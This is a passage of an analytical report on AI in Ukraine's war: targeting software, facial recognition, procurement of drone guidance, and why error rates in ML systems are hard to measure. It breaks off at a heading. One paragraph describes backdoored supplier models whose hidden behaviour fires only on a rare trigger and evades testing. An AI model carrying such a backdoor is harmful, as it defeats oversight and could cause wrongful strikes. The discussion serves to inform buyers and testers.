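Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelenskyy in Kyiv in June 2022, and by early 2024 more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using the company's products. Officials showed Bergengruen how the software helped them keep schools open and plan mine clearance, and the attorney general described using it to link alleged war crimes to evidence. Palantir provided its products for free, although its earnings data indicated that partner countries had contributed tens of millions to offset the cost. In January 2026 Ukraine and Palantir launched Brave1 Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and test AI models on real battlefield data.

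There is less evidence about targeting. A Palantir engineer's demonstration to Bergengruen shows that the battlefield software exists and can process this sort of data, but not how many strikes depend on it or how often its suggestions are wrong. The claim that the models improve with each strike also comes from Palantir.

Karp has gone much further and said that Palantir's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Bienvenue and colleagues note that independent verification of this remains limited. The claim is also vague, since it could mean that the software finds most of the targets, that it ranks them, or only that some data about most targets passes through it. An outsider would need a sample of strikes and a record of which system first identified each target to check any of these readings.

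In a defence ministry survey of around 10,000 service members, the most frequently used systems were Delta, Virazh-Tablet and Kropyva, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Palantir's software was not among them. But about 90% of the army serves at the tactical level, close to the fighting, so a tool used by a few planners of long-range strikes could matter a great deal and still hardly appear in the survey.

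Karp has since become more cautious. In *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, a 2026 interview with the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, he said of the country's targeting system that "parts of that system are us" and that Ukrainians had built a large part. This version is more believable because a chief executive rarely gains by sharing credit, although his audience would have enjoyed hearing it. The original claim may have been closer to the truth in 2022, when Ukraine had fewer tools of its own, but there isn't enough evidence to repeat it as fact for any year.

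### What changes when the state owns the software

Yaroslav Honchar, one of Delta's volunteer founders, told the New York Times that NATO had financed Delta. The army resisted it for years and kept using paper maps and radios. When headquarters deployed it in summer 2022, it had barely been tested in battle, according to The Japan Times. The defence minister did not order its use at all levels of the armed forces until 2025.

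Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has said that Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. The defence ministry reported that Delta had verified more than 130,000 damaged or destroyed targets in two months, or about 2,100 a day. The two figures are close, but they may come from the same records. Confirming a hit is also different from finding the target, so these figures don't measure Delta's share of targeting, just as Karp's statement doesn't measure Palantir's.

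State ownership solves some oversight problems. The defence ministry's own innovation centre develops and maintains Delta, so its engineers can inspect the code to see how it works, correct faults or change what the system records without asking a company. No supplier can withdraw it over a commercial dispute. By contrast, even Palantir's agreements with the government are confidential, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Advanced Technologies in the War in Ukraine*. Delta also keeps its data permanently. A user who clicks on a Russian howitzer can see when it was first spotted, how often it has been attacked and by which units. An investigator with the authority to open this history could learn a lot from it.

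The state still depends on foreign infrastructure to run Delta. The system's servers are abroad, which protects them from Russian strikes, and soldiers at the front often connect through Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Delta also changes quickly despite being state-owned. It had more than 30 software releases in 2022, so a check of one release might no longer have been valid two weeks later.

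A larger problem is that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence builds the Delta system, orders soldiers to use it and reports on its performance. In *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, the ministry announces that Delta passed an information-security validation. That is useful reassurance about hackers, but it doesn't establish whether the system labels objects correctly.

The published performance figures have the same weakness. In 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said that automatic detection was identifying 70% of unique pieces of enemy equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, UNITED24 Media reported. Like a hit rate, this figure leaves out civilian objects. It would be 70% whether the software also marked ten tractors or 200. CSIS adds that Avengers, the ministry's video-analysis software, can distinguish decoys from real targets, but gives no error rate. The ministry's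 *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* repeats its claim that AI saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching images for targets, but that figure is about speed.

Foreign buyers and partners could provide an outside check. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta, but it won't get access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). German engineers will therefore be able to test the software, but not on the scenes where Ukrainian forces rely on it. Britain may be better placed. An agreement it signed in August 2026 gives it access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs database for training AI models (Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). If the British check the labels before training on them, they could find mistakes that the Ukrainian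 ministry has missed.

### Searching for a face

Facial recognition software finds the face in a photograph, turns it into a list of numbers that describes its features, and compares that list with those already made from a gallery of other photographs. Similar faces produce similar lists. Any gallery face with a similarity score above a set threshold becomes a candidate, and a person decides whether any candidate is the same person.

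The false-match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people will score above the threshold. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is very low for checking one traveller against one passport. But searching a gallery of one million faces takes a million comparisons, so the same rate produces about ten false candidates per search on average. If the person is in the gallery and the software finds him, the user sees about eleven candidates, of whom one is right. If he isn't in the gallery, all ten or so are wrong, and the user may have no way of telling the two situations apart.

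These numbers are only an illustration. Clearview AI, the American company whose service Ukraine uses, has a far larger gallery, built by copying public photographs from the internet. The Kyiv Independent, relaying a Reuters report from the start of the war, put the gallery at over 10 billion photographs, with around 2 billion from the Russian social network VKontakte. By November 2023 it had reached 40 billion. If 1 in 100,000 comparisons gave a false match, a search of 40 billion images would produce 400,000 false candidates, so a service of this size has to use a much stricter threshold or show only the few highest-scoring matches. A stricter threshold makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery, especially when the photograph is blurred or the face is injured.

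Clearview says its algorithm can identify people with 99.85% accuracy, according to Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*. That figure can't replace the false-match rate, because a Ukrainian investigator would need to know how often a search using photographs as poor as those from the front returns the wrong person as the top match.

### From dead soldiers to living suspects

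Clearview offered Ukraine free access within days of the invasion, and its use grew quickly. The early figures in the table come from the New York Times, via IAPP's *Facial recognition use amid Russian invasion of Ukraine raises privacy concerns* (2022). The later figures come from Bergengruen, who got the number of searches from Clearview.

| | April 2022 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | more than 200 accounts | more than 1,500 officials |
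| Ukrainian agencies | 5 | 18 |
| Searches so far | more than 5,000 | at least 350,000 |

Bergengruen's 2024 article repeats the later figures for users and agencies. Those figures are nearly three years old, and current use could be very different.

At first, Ukrainian officials emphasised the use of facial recognition to identify the dead. By mid-April 2022 they reported scanning the faces of more than 8,600 dead Russian soldiers and contacting the families of 582, according to IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022). Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, told Reuters that this was a courtesy to the soldiers' mothers, in remarks quoted by BioEdge. He also said that families had claimed a high proportion of the remains (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*). If so, that is better evidence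 of the software's accuracy than Clearview's own claims, because relatives can recognise a body.

openDemocracy's *Does facial recognition tech in Ukraine’s war bring killer robots nearer?*, a critical essay from 2022, noted that public statements had so far described the use as limited to dead soldiers. In practice it was already wider. *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, another summary of the New York Times reporting from April 2022, says that police had also identified prisoners of war and confirmed the identities of civilians travelling in Ukraine.

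By November 2023 officials were using Clearview to look for infiltrators at checkpoints, process people who had lost their documents and find alleged collaborators. Prosecutors for Crimea had used it to identify more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia and 198 children whom Russia had taken from Ukraine. The State Bureau of Investigation mentioned cases unrelated to the war, including some involving drug dealers. Some of these uses are valuable, and there may have been no other way to search for the missing children. But the harm from a false match depends on the use, and can range from telling the wrong family that a soldier has died to detaining an innocent person at a checkpoint.

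Ukrainian officials told Bergengruen that Clearview had helped them identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. If each search covered one face, about two thirds of the 350,000 searches would have identified a Russian, even though officials also used the service for children, travellers and Ukrainian suspects. Either the software works very well on battlefield photographs, or officials sometimes counted a likely match as an identification. The total doesn't show how many identifications anyone confirmed by other means.

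Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, described several safeguards to The Record. Users enter a case number and a type of crime before each search, an administrator at each agency can see who searched and why, and the company can cut off access. These measures should discourage an officer from looking up a neighbour, but they would not reveal that an officer with a valid case number had chosen the wrong face.

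None of these accounts describes Ukrainian forces using a face match to decide whom to attack. The openDemocracy essay warns that someone could build the technology into autonomous weapons, but acknowledges that Clearview's support for Ukraine does not include this.

### Whether language models choose targets

Ukrainian government and military software now includes general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Diia.AI, a civilian government assistant, runs on Google's Gemini model, according to *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Delta has an AI assistant for all its users, but the defence ministry describes it as a help desk. A soldier can ask it how to draw a route on the map, and it answers from a fixed set of documents.

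SPECTR, an assistant from the defence ministry's AI centre, is much closer to targeting. The New York Times described it in August 2026 as essentially a chatbot that connects to Delta and other software, and said commanders would soon be able to test it when planning attacks. In September several combat units were already testing it, according to UNN's *It will predict the enemy's actions*. The developers want it to find patterns in combat data, recommend plans and predict Russian moves. Such a chatbot almost certainly contains a language model, but UNN doesn't name one, and neither report describes SPECTR selecting or ranking individual targets.

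There is therefore no reliable public evidence that a general-purpose language model chooses targets for Ukraine, but given the secrecy, this is only weak evidence that none does. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the AI centre, has said he wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command (Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026)).

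A language model could also affect targeting without ranking anything. CSIS reported that Delta's developers planned to use AI to extract information from text and turn it into objects on the map. If such a tool misread "the tank left the school" as "the tank is at the school", an officer would see an ordinary marker on the map and would find the mistake only by opening the original message.

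## How the tools are bought, donated and adopted by units

Guidance modules, data platforms and facial recognition services reach Ukrainian units by five main routes. A company gives its product away, an ally donates it, the state buys it centrally, a unit orders it, or soldiers simply start using it. The routes differ in how much of the standard six-phase purchase process they follow, which Goussac and Boulanin describe in their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

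The requirements phase is especially important for AI. Officials could specify then that a module may mistake a civilian van for a military truck in, for example, no more than one case in a hundred. The contract could then oblige the supplier to prove that the module meets this limit. Goussac and Boulanin warn that such requirements may be difficult to add later. The table shows roughly how each route affects the six phases, although individual cases differ.

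| Route | Need and requirements | Offers and selection | Contract and delivery | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free provision by a company | The product arrives before anyone writes requirements | Usually no rival offers | The company has most say over the terms | Only if the user organises one |
| Donation by an ally | The donor decides what it can give | The donor selects | The donor holds the contract | Donor and user each see part of the results |
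| Central purchase | The General Staff states the need | Ranking or tender | The procurement agency holds the contract | Combat data feeds the ranking |
| Direct purchase by a unit | The unit knows its need but rarely writes requirements | The unit compares products in a catalogue | The agency or the unit deals with the maker | Hit data and the unit's own experience |
| Informal adoption | The user decides | The user decides | The maker's public terms, if any | None |

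### Gifts from companies and allies

Clearview and Palantir gave Ukraine their products for free. This helped a country under attack because agencies could start work without waiting for a budget or a tender. But rival suppliers have to produce evidence in a tender, and an agency that pays nothing has little leverage to demand test reports. Once hundreds of officials rely on a product, their managers are more likely to look for ways to keep it than to question the need for it.

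When an ally buys a product and donates it to Ukraine, the ally is the vendor's customer. The 33,000 Auterion guidance kits for Ukraine came under a Pentagon contract, so Auterion's contractual duties are to the Pentagon. Ukrainian pilots learn how the kits behave in combat, but they can't use that contract to demand a correction. A donated product can still be at least as safe as one that Ukraine bought. The donor may have tested it more thoroughly than a Ukrainian unit could, and the tests will help the unit if the donor passes on the results with the product.

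### Central purchase by ranking and by price

Central purchasing keeps the most phases. The General Staff says what the army needs, and the Defense Procurement Agency contracts for it. The agency's director, Arsen Zhumadilov, told LB.ua in June that since March 2026 the General Staff has had to choose from the defence ministry's product ranking. A product enters the ranking if units order it on the state's online marketplaces and it performs well in Mission Control, the army's software for managing drone missions.

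The ranking relies on past use instead of detailed promises from the maker, which is an advantage because combat is a harder test than a sales demonstration. But Zhumadilov acknowledged that rankings strengthen established makers, since smaller firms get fewer orders and therefore have fewer recorded successes. Suppose a large maker sells 10,000 drones and 40% hit their targets, while a small one sells 500 and 70% hit. A ranking by total hits would put the large maker far ahead, with 4,000 hits to 350, even though its drones hit less often. A ranking by hit rate would fix that, but it wouldn't show how often either drone hit the wrong thing.

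The ministry has started to add tenders, partly to save money and partly to let smaller makers in. According to a later interview in LB.ua, they run alongside the ranking and the main criterion is the lowest price. This rewards suppliers for meeting the specification as cheaply as possible. If the specification covers lock distance and speed but not wrong identifications, a maker that spends more on better identification will probably lose. A limit on errors would therefore make the most difference in these tenders, and it would apply equally to every bidder.

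### Brave1 Market, from listing to feedback

Ukrainian units shop on two linked websites. The Ministry of Digital Transformation and Brave1 opened Brave1 Market, a catalogue, in April 2025. DOT-Chain Defence opened in July and belongs to the Defense Procurement Agency, which also handles contracts and payment.

When Brave1 Market launched, makers had to pass verification through the Ukrainian Startup Fund's website and then email Brave1 a request with proof to list a product, according to *Brave1 Market Launches in Ukraine* (2025). Products did not need codification, the defence ministry's procedure for registering military equipment. UNITED24 Media reported that the market mixed codified and uncodified products so that soldiers would not have to wait for certification. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes how Brave1 also assesses its projects for legal compliance.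 But Brave1 had evaluated just over 500 proposals by early 2025, and the market opened with more than 1,000 products, so probably not every listing had undergone this assessment.

Soldiers log in with Diia, the Ukrainian government's app. Only verified military personnel can see details of sensitive equipment, which are in a separate catalogue they open through Delta. Janes reported that, at launch, the buyer then had to contact the manufacturer directly and the unit paid from its own funds.

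Since August 2025 units have also been able to pay with combat points. They earn points for confirmed hits and for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation missions, according to Censor.NET's *Through Brave1 Market, military ordered over 500 thousand drones for combat points*. The unit orders from the maker, and DOT-Chain Defence handles payment and delivery. An undated Defense Procurement Agency guide states that points can buy small uncodified FPV drones, which have not completed the state's registration procedure. At the time, the agency's own marketplace listed only codified drones.

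Units can also spend a budget directly on the DOT-Chain Defence marketplace. The agency signs a contract with each maker before listing its products, and in March 2026 it paid only after delivery, according to LB.ua's *Сім місяців роботи DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). It has since begun paying some makers in advance to give them working capital, according to Censor.NET's *Half million drones for front* (2026). By November 2026 the marketplace had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items, worth over 100 billion hryvnias, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026), a summary of Ukrainian news reports. One in five drones the agency buys now goes through the marketplace, according to Mukhina's *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (2026).

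Makers can easily stay on this marketplace. Zhumadilov said the agency turns away only firms that are under sanctions, bankrupt or selling imports, and by June it had not disqualified anyone. It fines makers fairly often for late deliveries. If a unit complains about poor service, agency staff contact the maker but don't punish it or stop orders. He said the agency might eventually write service deadlines into contracts, but he was cautious because he sees any regulation as a restriction. The interview dealt with late deliveries and unhelpful managers, and the agency might respond more strongly if a drone attacked a civilian car.

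Makers have two quick ways to learn about problems, such as a module that keeps losing its target. A buyer for one unit told Forces News that soldiers can phone makers for help with a fault, even late at night. The state also collects data on how well products perform and uses it to decide which ones to order in larger numbers.

### Who would ask about error rates

For example, the maker of AURA AI, the module that highlights possible targets and sorts vehicles by class, could offer it on Brave1 Market as a component, or a drone company could sell it as part of a finished drone. The published launch instructions require proof of verification but set no performance standard.

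To apply for codification, the maker must submit five documents, according to the defence ministry's *Codification of military equipment samples*: a description with performance characteristics, a test programme, a test report, draft technical conditions and information about the design documents. The test report must confirm each characteristic that the maker declares. The maker would therefore have to prove a claim that AURA AI labels no more than 2% of civilian vans as armoured vehicles, but if it declares only the distance at which the module can lock on, this list of documents doesn't require it to measure such errors.

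The published steps give several people a chance to ask about error rates, but they don't require anyone to do so. The official who handles the application could ask, as could the agency before it signs a contract or the unit before it orders. The ministry may also have internal rules for AI. The defence ministry and Brave1 tested AI guidance in September 2026, but that trial measured whether drones hit a target that a pilot had already chosen. The ministry could close this accountability gap by adding a line on error rates to the list of characteristics that makers have to declare.

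### What speed is worth

Ukraine turned to cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery. Goussac and Boulanin note that the enemy can cancel out an AI advance within months. Taras Chmut, who sits on the procurement agency's supervisory board, argued in LB.ua that traditional buying for the warehouse gets the army "some drone" when a unit needs one with particular characteristics now. He has an interest in the agency's success, but delivery times support his argument. Products in stock arrive in eight days on average and pre-orders in about a month and a half, according to h.ua. Brave1 Market cut delivery from several months to about a week, according to Forces News.

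Buying quickly also helps units choose better. A brigade that faces heavy jamming in a forest needs a different module from one that fights over open fields, and brigades usually know this before the General Staff does. If a module works poorly, the unit can order a different one the next month, whereas a slow central purchase could leave it with thousands of unsuitable drones.

However, the state can check products and still deliver them quickly. Suppose a new module works for six months before Russian forces adapt to it. If buying it took 18 months, it would arrive a year too late. A two-week check before listing would take up about 8% of those six months, and once the module had passed, every later order could still arrive in eight days. A two-week delay could lead to soldiers' deaths if they badly needed the module, so an emergency exception would make sense. But most of the 1,800 products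 in the catalogue are probably not that urgent.

### What a single unit cannot see

Goussac writes in an earlier essay for SIPRI that letting units buy AI can reduce red tape, but warns that officials who understand AI well enough to see through the industry's hype may never review the decision.

Drone pilots at the front can usually judge a tool's reliability better than officials can. If a module loses every third target, its pilots will notice within days, and the unit will buy something else. A market with many demanding buyers may deal with bad steering better than any ministry could.

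It works much less well for rare mistakes. Suppose a module leads to a strike on the wrong object once in 500 flights. A unit that flies it 100 times has an 18% chance of seeing this happen at least once, and would probably blame bad luck or pilot error. If 100 units each fly it 100 times, there will be about 20 such strikes, but nearly every unit affected will know of only one. Someone who collected reports from all the units could see the pattern, but the points system gives them little reason to report mistakes.

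Buyers also have less reason to care about some errors than others. When a module fails to lock, the unit loses a drone and its target, so it has a strong motive to complain. If the module mislabels civilian cars as military vehicles, the harm falls mainly on civilians, who have no say in the purchase. Most soldiers don't want to kill civilians, but they can't choose a safer module if nobody has measured which is safer.

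### Tools that nobody bought

Soldiers can also adopt commercial software without any purchase. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) defines this "shadow" adoption as units adapting commercial or open-source AI for their own missions outside formal purchasing. For example, an officer might use a public chatbot to summarise intelligence reports. Because the tool costs little or nothing, headquarters receives no invoice showing that it is in use.

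Kreps's Ukrainian example is messaging apps. Soldiers at first coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because these were convenient, although the apps leaked data about who was contacting whom and scattered the records of what people had said. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices and warned that Russian forces could use it to track movements or adjust missile strikes. Kreps argues that public AI services could repeat this pattern. That is plausible, but she doesn't document a Ukrainian unit choosing targets with such a service.

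Informal adoption skips all six phases, which makes it the hardest route to check. A soldier with a phone and an urgent task can ignore a ban. Kreps proposes that commanders provide approved tools for common tasks, train soldiers in the risks of public ones, and have units report any unapproved use that continues. Reporting will work only if soldiers don't expect punishment for admitting what they use. Soldiers will also go back to public tools if the approved ones aren't good enough.

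### The American fast track

The United States has spent more than a decade trying to buy commercial technology faster. In 2015 it set up what is now the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that connects the Pentagon with Silicon Valley. The office issues public calls, known as commercial solutions openings, in which companies offer existing technology to meet a military need. The resulting agreements avoid the usual federal purchasing regulations, so the office can pay for a prototype quickly.

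The Pentagon used this method for Replicator, an August 2023 initiative that drew on Ukraine's use of cheap drones. It aimed to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, whereas a normal purchase takes several years. Large AI companies have also benefited from fast purchasing. Kreps mentions that Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million with firms such as OpenAI and Google avoided long acquisition delays.

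The shortcut changes the purchasing rules, but Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, still applies. It requires officials to verify a system's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve the system before formal development and fielding. On paper, an American supplier of an autonomous weapon therefore faces a much stricter examination than a Ukrainian maker that lists an uncodified drone.

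It is less clear what the supplier must prove under its contract. A Pentagon plan from 2022 called for standard contract clauses on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens if a system can't be used in line with the department's ethical principles, but this doesn't show that fast contracts contain them. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how officials can apply this guidance on Replicator's schedule. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War added to the pressure when he told his department in a memorandum to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The next month, Goussac and Boulanin wrote that public documents still didn't resolve the conflict between buying quickly and thoroughly reviewing a system's legality, safety and ethics.

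### The British fast track

Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, which the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2024, allows up to five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. These limits cover a whole programme, so they are not directly comparable with Ukraine's eight-day figure, which covers only the delivery of a product already developed, listed and in a warehouse.

The model's default method is spiral development. The ministry fields a basic version quickly and improves it with experience, because a perfect version might arrive too late. Software engineers have worked in a similar way since the 1980s, when Barry Boehm showed that fixed sequences of steps worked badly for complex software. But the basic version of a weapon might lack a safeguard that the developers plan to add later. A buyer can prevent this by deciding at the start which safeguards the first version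 must have.

The British procurement model has experts challenge a programme at its start. But Goussac and Boulanin found that it doesn't set out how the Ministry of Defence's commitments on responsible AI apply to a purchase. A separate directive requires safe and responsible practice in every defence project that includes AI. Each command has also named a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that the command has the right processes. The ministry is trying out the AI Model Arena, a platform that scores companies' models against its own benchmarks.

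Britain has gone further than Ukraine in naming people who are responsible for AI. But a senior officer who oversees processes may never ask a particular supplier how often its software confuses a van with a military truck. To close the gap completely, the ministry would have to make someone on each project responsible for asking, and let that person reject the product if the error rate is too high.

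### Whether SIPRI's remedies could work in wartime

Goussac and Boulanin, whose study the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries helped to fund, recommend that states build their legal obligations and AI commitments into purchasing, especially into requirements and contracts. They also want states to discuss military AI purchasing with one another and to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, required documents and test methods. They argue that buyers need an independent way to test suppliers' claims, either with their own experts or with outside evaluators they trust.

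Published expectations would suit Ukraine well. The procurement agency already signs contracts before it lists products, so a new requirement at that point wouldn't slow the delivery of anything already on sale. There are also few enough products to test. Brave1 Market had 46 AI products in August 2026, according to the defence ministry. If each product took one team a week, four teams could test them all in about 12 weeks. Meanwhile, the products could stay on sale with a label warning units that nobody had yet tested them independently.

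Contracts might be even easier to change. Zhumadilov said that when brigades ran their own purchasing, the market had to deal with hundreds of different contracts and rules. The agency could now add a single clause to its contracts that requires makers to measure wrong identifications and hand over the results. DOT-Chain Defence already combines centralised contracting with free choice by units.

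One serious objection is that published error rates could help Russian forces design better decoys by showing which objects confuse a module. Ukraine could avoid most of this risk by publishing the test method and keeping the results in the closed catalogue. The other serious objection, the shortage of experts, is harder to solve. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that testing AI takes a lot of resources and that militaries lack skilled staff. Ukraine would have to take some of its testers from companies or units that also need them. Allies that want to learn from Ukrainian technology could lend experts in return.

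International discussion would do little for a brigade that needs drones next week, but it matters more for countries studying Ukraine's methods. Sweden has authorised its procurement agency to cooperate with Ukrainian authorities, according to Goussac's SIPRI essay. A country at peace that copies the marketplace has time to test products before units can order them, because a few weeks' delay will not leave its soldiers without drones under fire.

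## What testing can establish before a system is used

A contract can limit wrong identifications only if someone can measure them. To measure how often a conventional weapon such as a shell fails, testers fire a sample from a production batch, count the duds, and assume that the rest of the batch will behave the same way. This works because the shells are nearly identical, engineers understand the fuse, and nobody alters the shells in the warehouse afterwards. Software that learns from data doesn't fit these assumptions well.

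### Why machine learning is hard to test

A vision model's behaviour depends on its training images as well as its code. Two companies could train the same free model on different pictures and find that only one of the resulting products recognises a snow-covered lorry. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, therefore treat the quality and origin of the data as something a buyer has to check alongside the code.

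The conditions also vary too much for testers to cover them all. One picture of every combination of ten vehicle types, ten kinds of weather, ten backgrounds, ten angles and ten kinds of camouflage would require 100,000 pictures. That set still wouldn't include plastic sheeting propped around a propane tank. Testers have to pick a sample of conditions and hope that the ones they left out are similar.

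When the software fails, the cause is hard to find. Engineers can take a dud shell apart, and in ordinary software they can usually trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Britain's directive on military AI, acknowledges that such tracing is often not possible in machine learning. It may be impossible to explain why the software labelled a particular truck as it did. The ministry therefore relies on measured performance. This is reasonable, but a tester who sees a module mistake one tractor for a tank can only guess which other tractors it will get wrong.

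Software that acts more independently is even harder to test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) covers agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. With such systems, testers can rely less on the usual assumptions that they can specify the inputs beforehand, that behaviour is repeatable and that the evidence stays current. A guidance module is simpler, and replaying the same video through it should normally give much the same result. An assistant that recommends whole battle plans would be among the harder systems to test.

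### What the buyer of a finished product cannot see

A military that buys a finished model may not know what was in the training data, as it would if it had helped to develop the model. Under the British directive, training data should come from sensors like those on the final system. If a model was trained on sharp daylight photographs, its results may be a poor guide to how it will perform with a cheap analogue camera at dusk.

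Unknown training data can also make the buyer's own test unreliable, because a model may do very well on pictures it has already seen. The directive requires developers to keep training, test and verification data separate, and an independent team to use the verification data. A buyer who can't check this can film new scenes and show them to nobody before the test.

A buyer can measure what a product does even if its code is closed, but such tests are bad at finding behaviour that only a rare, specific input triggers. Lugo and Davis warn that models from outside suppliers can carry backdoors, which are hidden behaviours of this kind. If the trigger is an odd pattern painted on a roof, thousands of ordinary test flights could miss the backdoor.

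Sellers that run their own tests can also mislead buyers without lying, by publishing only their best results. A module that fails on 5% of flights has a 36% chance of completing 20 flights without a failure. If its maker runs three series of 20 flights and publishes the best one, the chance of a perfect published result rises to 74%. A buyer can avoid this by agreeing on the number of flights beforehand and asking for every result.

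### How many clean trials are enough

Even honest tests establish less than people tend to expect. If a module fails with probability *p* on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system completes *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than a few dozen. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a run with no failures would have been less than 5% likely.

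| Trials with no failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% |

A supplier who reports 60 flawless trials hasn't ruled out a failure rate of about one in 20 flights. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% takes 299 flawless trials, or 473 in total if one fails. Two hits in two attempts are enough to pass Ukraine's September 2026 guidance trial, but a module that misses more than three quarters of the time could also get that result.

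These figures are upper bounds. A module with 60 clean flights probably fails much less than 5% of the time, and engineers who have tested ten similar modules have evidence that the formula leaves out. But when a failure means a strike on a minibus, it is sensible to consider the worst rate that the evidence allows.

The formula also makes many real tests look stronger than they are, because it assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty flights over one field on one sunny afternoon mostly show how the system performs in those conditions. If a team flies ten times in each of six settings, and the setting determines whether a flight succeeds, the team has closer to six trials than sixty, and the bound for six is 39%.

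A trial also has to include conditions in which the module could make the mistake being tested for. To find out whether it confuses vans with armoured vehicles, the tester has to put vans in front of the camera. A flight towards a lone tank on an empty range can only reveal other faults, such as bad steering.

### What an update does to the evidence

The 299 flights are evidence only about the version that flew. When the maker releases a new version, testing has to start again unless someone can show that the change couldn't have affected the result. This is easy to show for a new battery display but very hard for a retrained vision model, because retraining can change the model's response to any image, including ones it used to get right. Engineers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

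At 20 flights a day, 299 flights take 15 working days. If the maker updates the module every two weeks, testers would never finish testing one version before the next replaced it. If the updates arrive remotely, the testers may not know that the version they are testing is out of date.

The British directive requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. Testers can do much of this without a drone by running each new version on a library of recorded video in which every vehicle is correctly labelled. This checks recognition but not flight, and the testers have to keep part of the library secret so that developers can't tune the software to it. The directive also calls for fresh proof after a substantial change such as a new processor, which would affect any drone maker that switches suppliers when parts run short.

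Software can also help keep the paperwork current. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes the Evidential Tool Bus, a civilian framework that produces a new timestamped assurance record with each patch. An inspector can then see what changed and why, although the record's reliability depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

### The same detector on a busier road

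A module can pass a fair test and still perform much worse elsewhere because more civilians are present. For example, a detector might flag 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. On a test range with 100 of each, it flags 95 military vehicles and two civilian ones, so about 2% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. On a road with 100 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it flags 95 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones, so about 30% of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

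The share of flagged vehicles that are civilian depends on the mix of traffic as well as the detector. A supplier's claim that "only 2% of flagged vehicles were civilian" therefore reflects the test range as much as the product. A buyer should instead ask what share of civilian vehicles the detector flags, because that figure can be combined with the traffic where a unit will fly. The buyer should also ask whether the figure applies to each frame or each vehicle, since a camera sees the same van in hundreds of frames and an error in one might be enough to flag it.

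A pilot who checks each suggestion will catch some of the mistakes. If the pilot rejects three quarters of the wrong suggestions and none of the right ones, ten of the remaining 105 targets are still civilian, or nearly one in ten.

To get back to 2% on the busy road, the detector would have to flag no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. By the formula above, showing this takes a test on 2,995 civilian vehicles without a single false flag. A drone over a motorway could film that many in an afternoon. The tester would also want some cars from near the front, which look different, with mud, netting and missing windows, but a shortage of test data is still a poor reason not to measure this error.

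The other option is to limit where units use the detector. The British directive allows for limits on place, time and function that keep the risk within known bounds. A detector too crude for a town may be acceptable along trenches that civilians left years ago.

### Combat as a test

Ukrainian units try out products in combat on a scale no test range could match, and for some purposes this is the best test available. The jamming is real, the pilots are tired, the enemy is trying to defeat the product, and crews soon notice if the steering fails under these conditions.

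A test counts only the failures that somebody records, and units may not record every wrongful strike. If they record one in ten, 299 combat flights with no recorded wrongful strike show only that the true rate is no higher than about 10%, rather than the 1% limit that would apply if they recorded every one. In general, the upper limit has to be divided by the share of wrongful strikes that units record. If they record none, even a million flights without a recorded wrongful strike put no limit on the true rate. Ukraine's published hit figures don't include this share, so nobody can use them to set an upper limit on the rate of wrongful strikes.

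The share is probably low. Jamming and the points system both make complete records less likely, and wrecks and victims may lie in enemy-held territory. As a result, each army probably knows more about the other side's failures than its own, because the drones that come down within its reach are the enemy's.

Combat results also go out of date even if nobody updates the product. When the Estonian start-up KrattWorks sent its first Ghost Dragon reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in mid-2022, its officers thought they had about six months before they would need to rethink the design, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

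Units can learn about jamming and steering during combat, but testers should look for wrong identifications beforehand by running the system on recorded video.

### What happened to Anduril's drones

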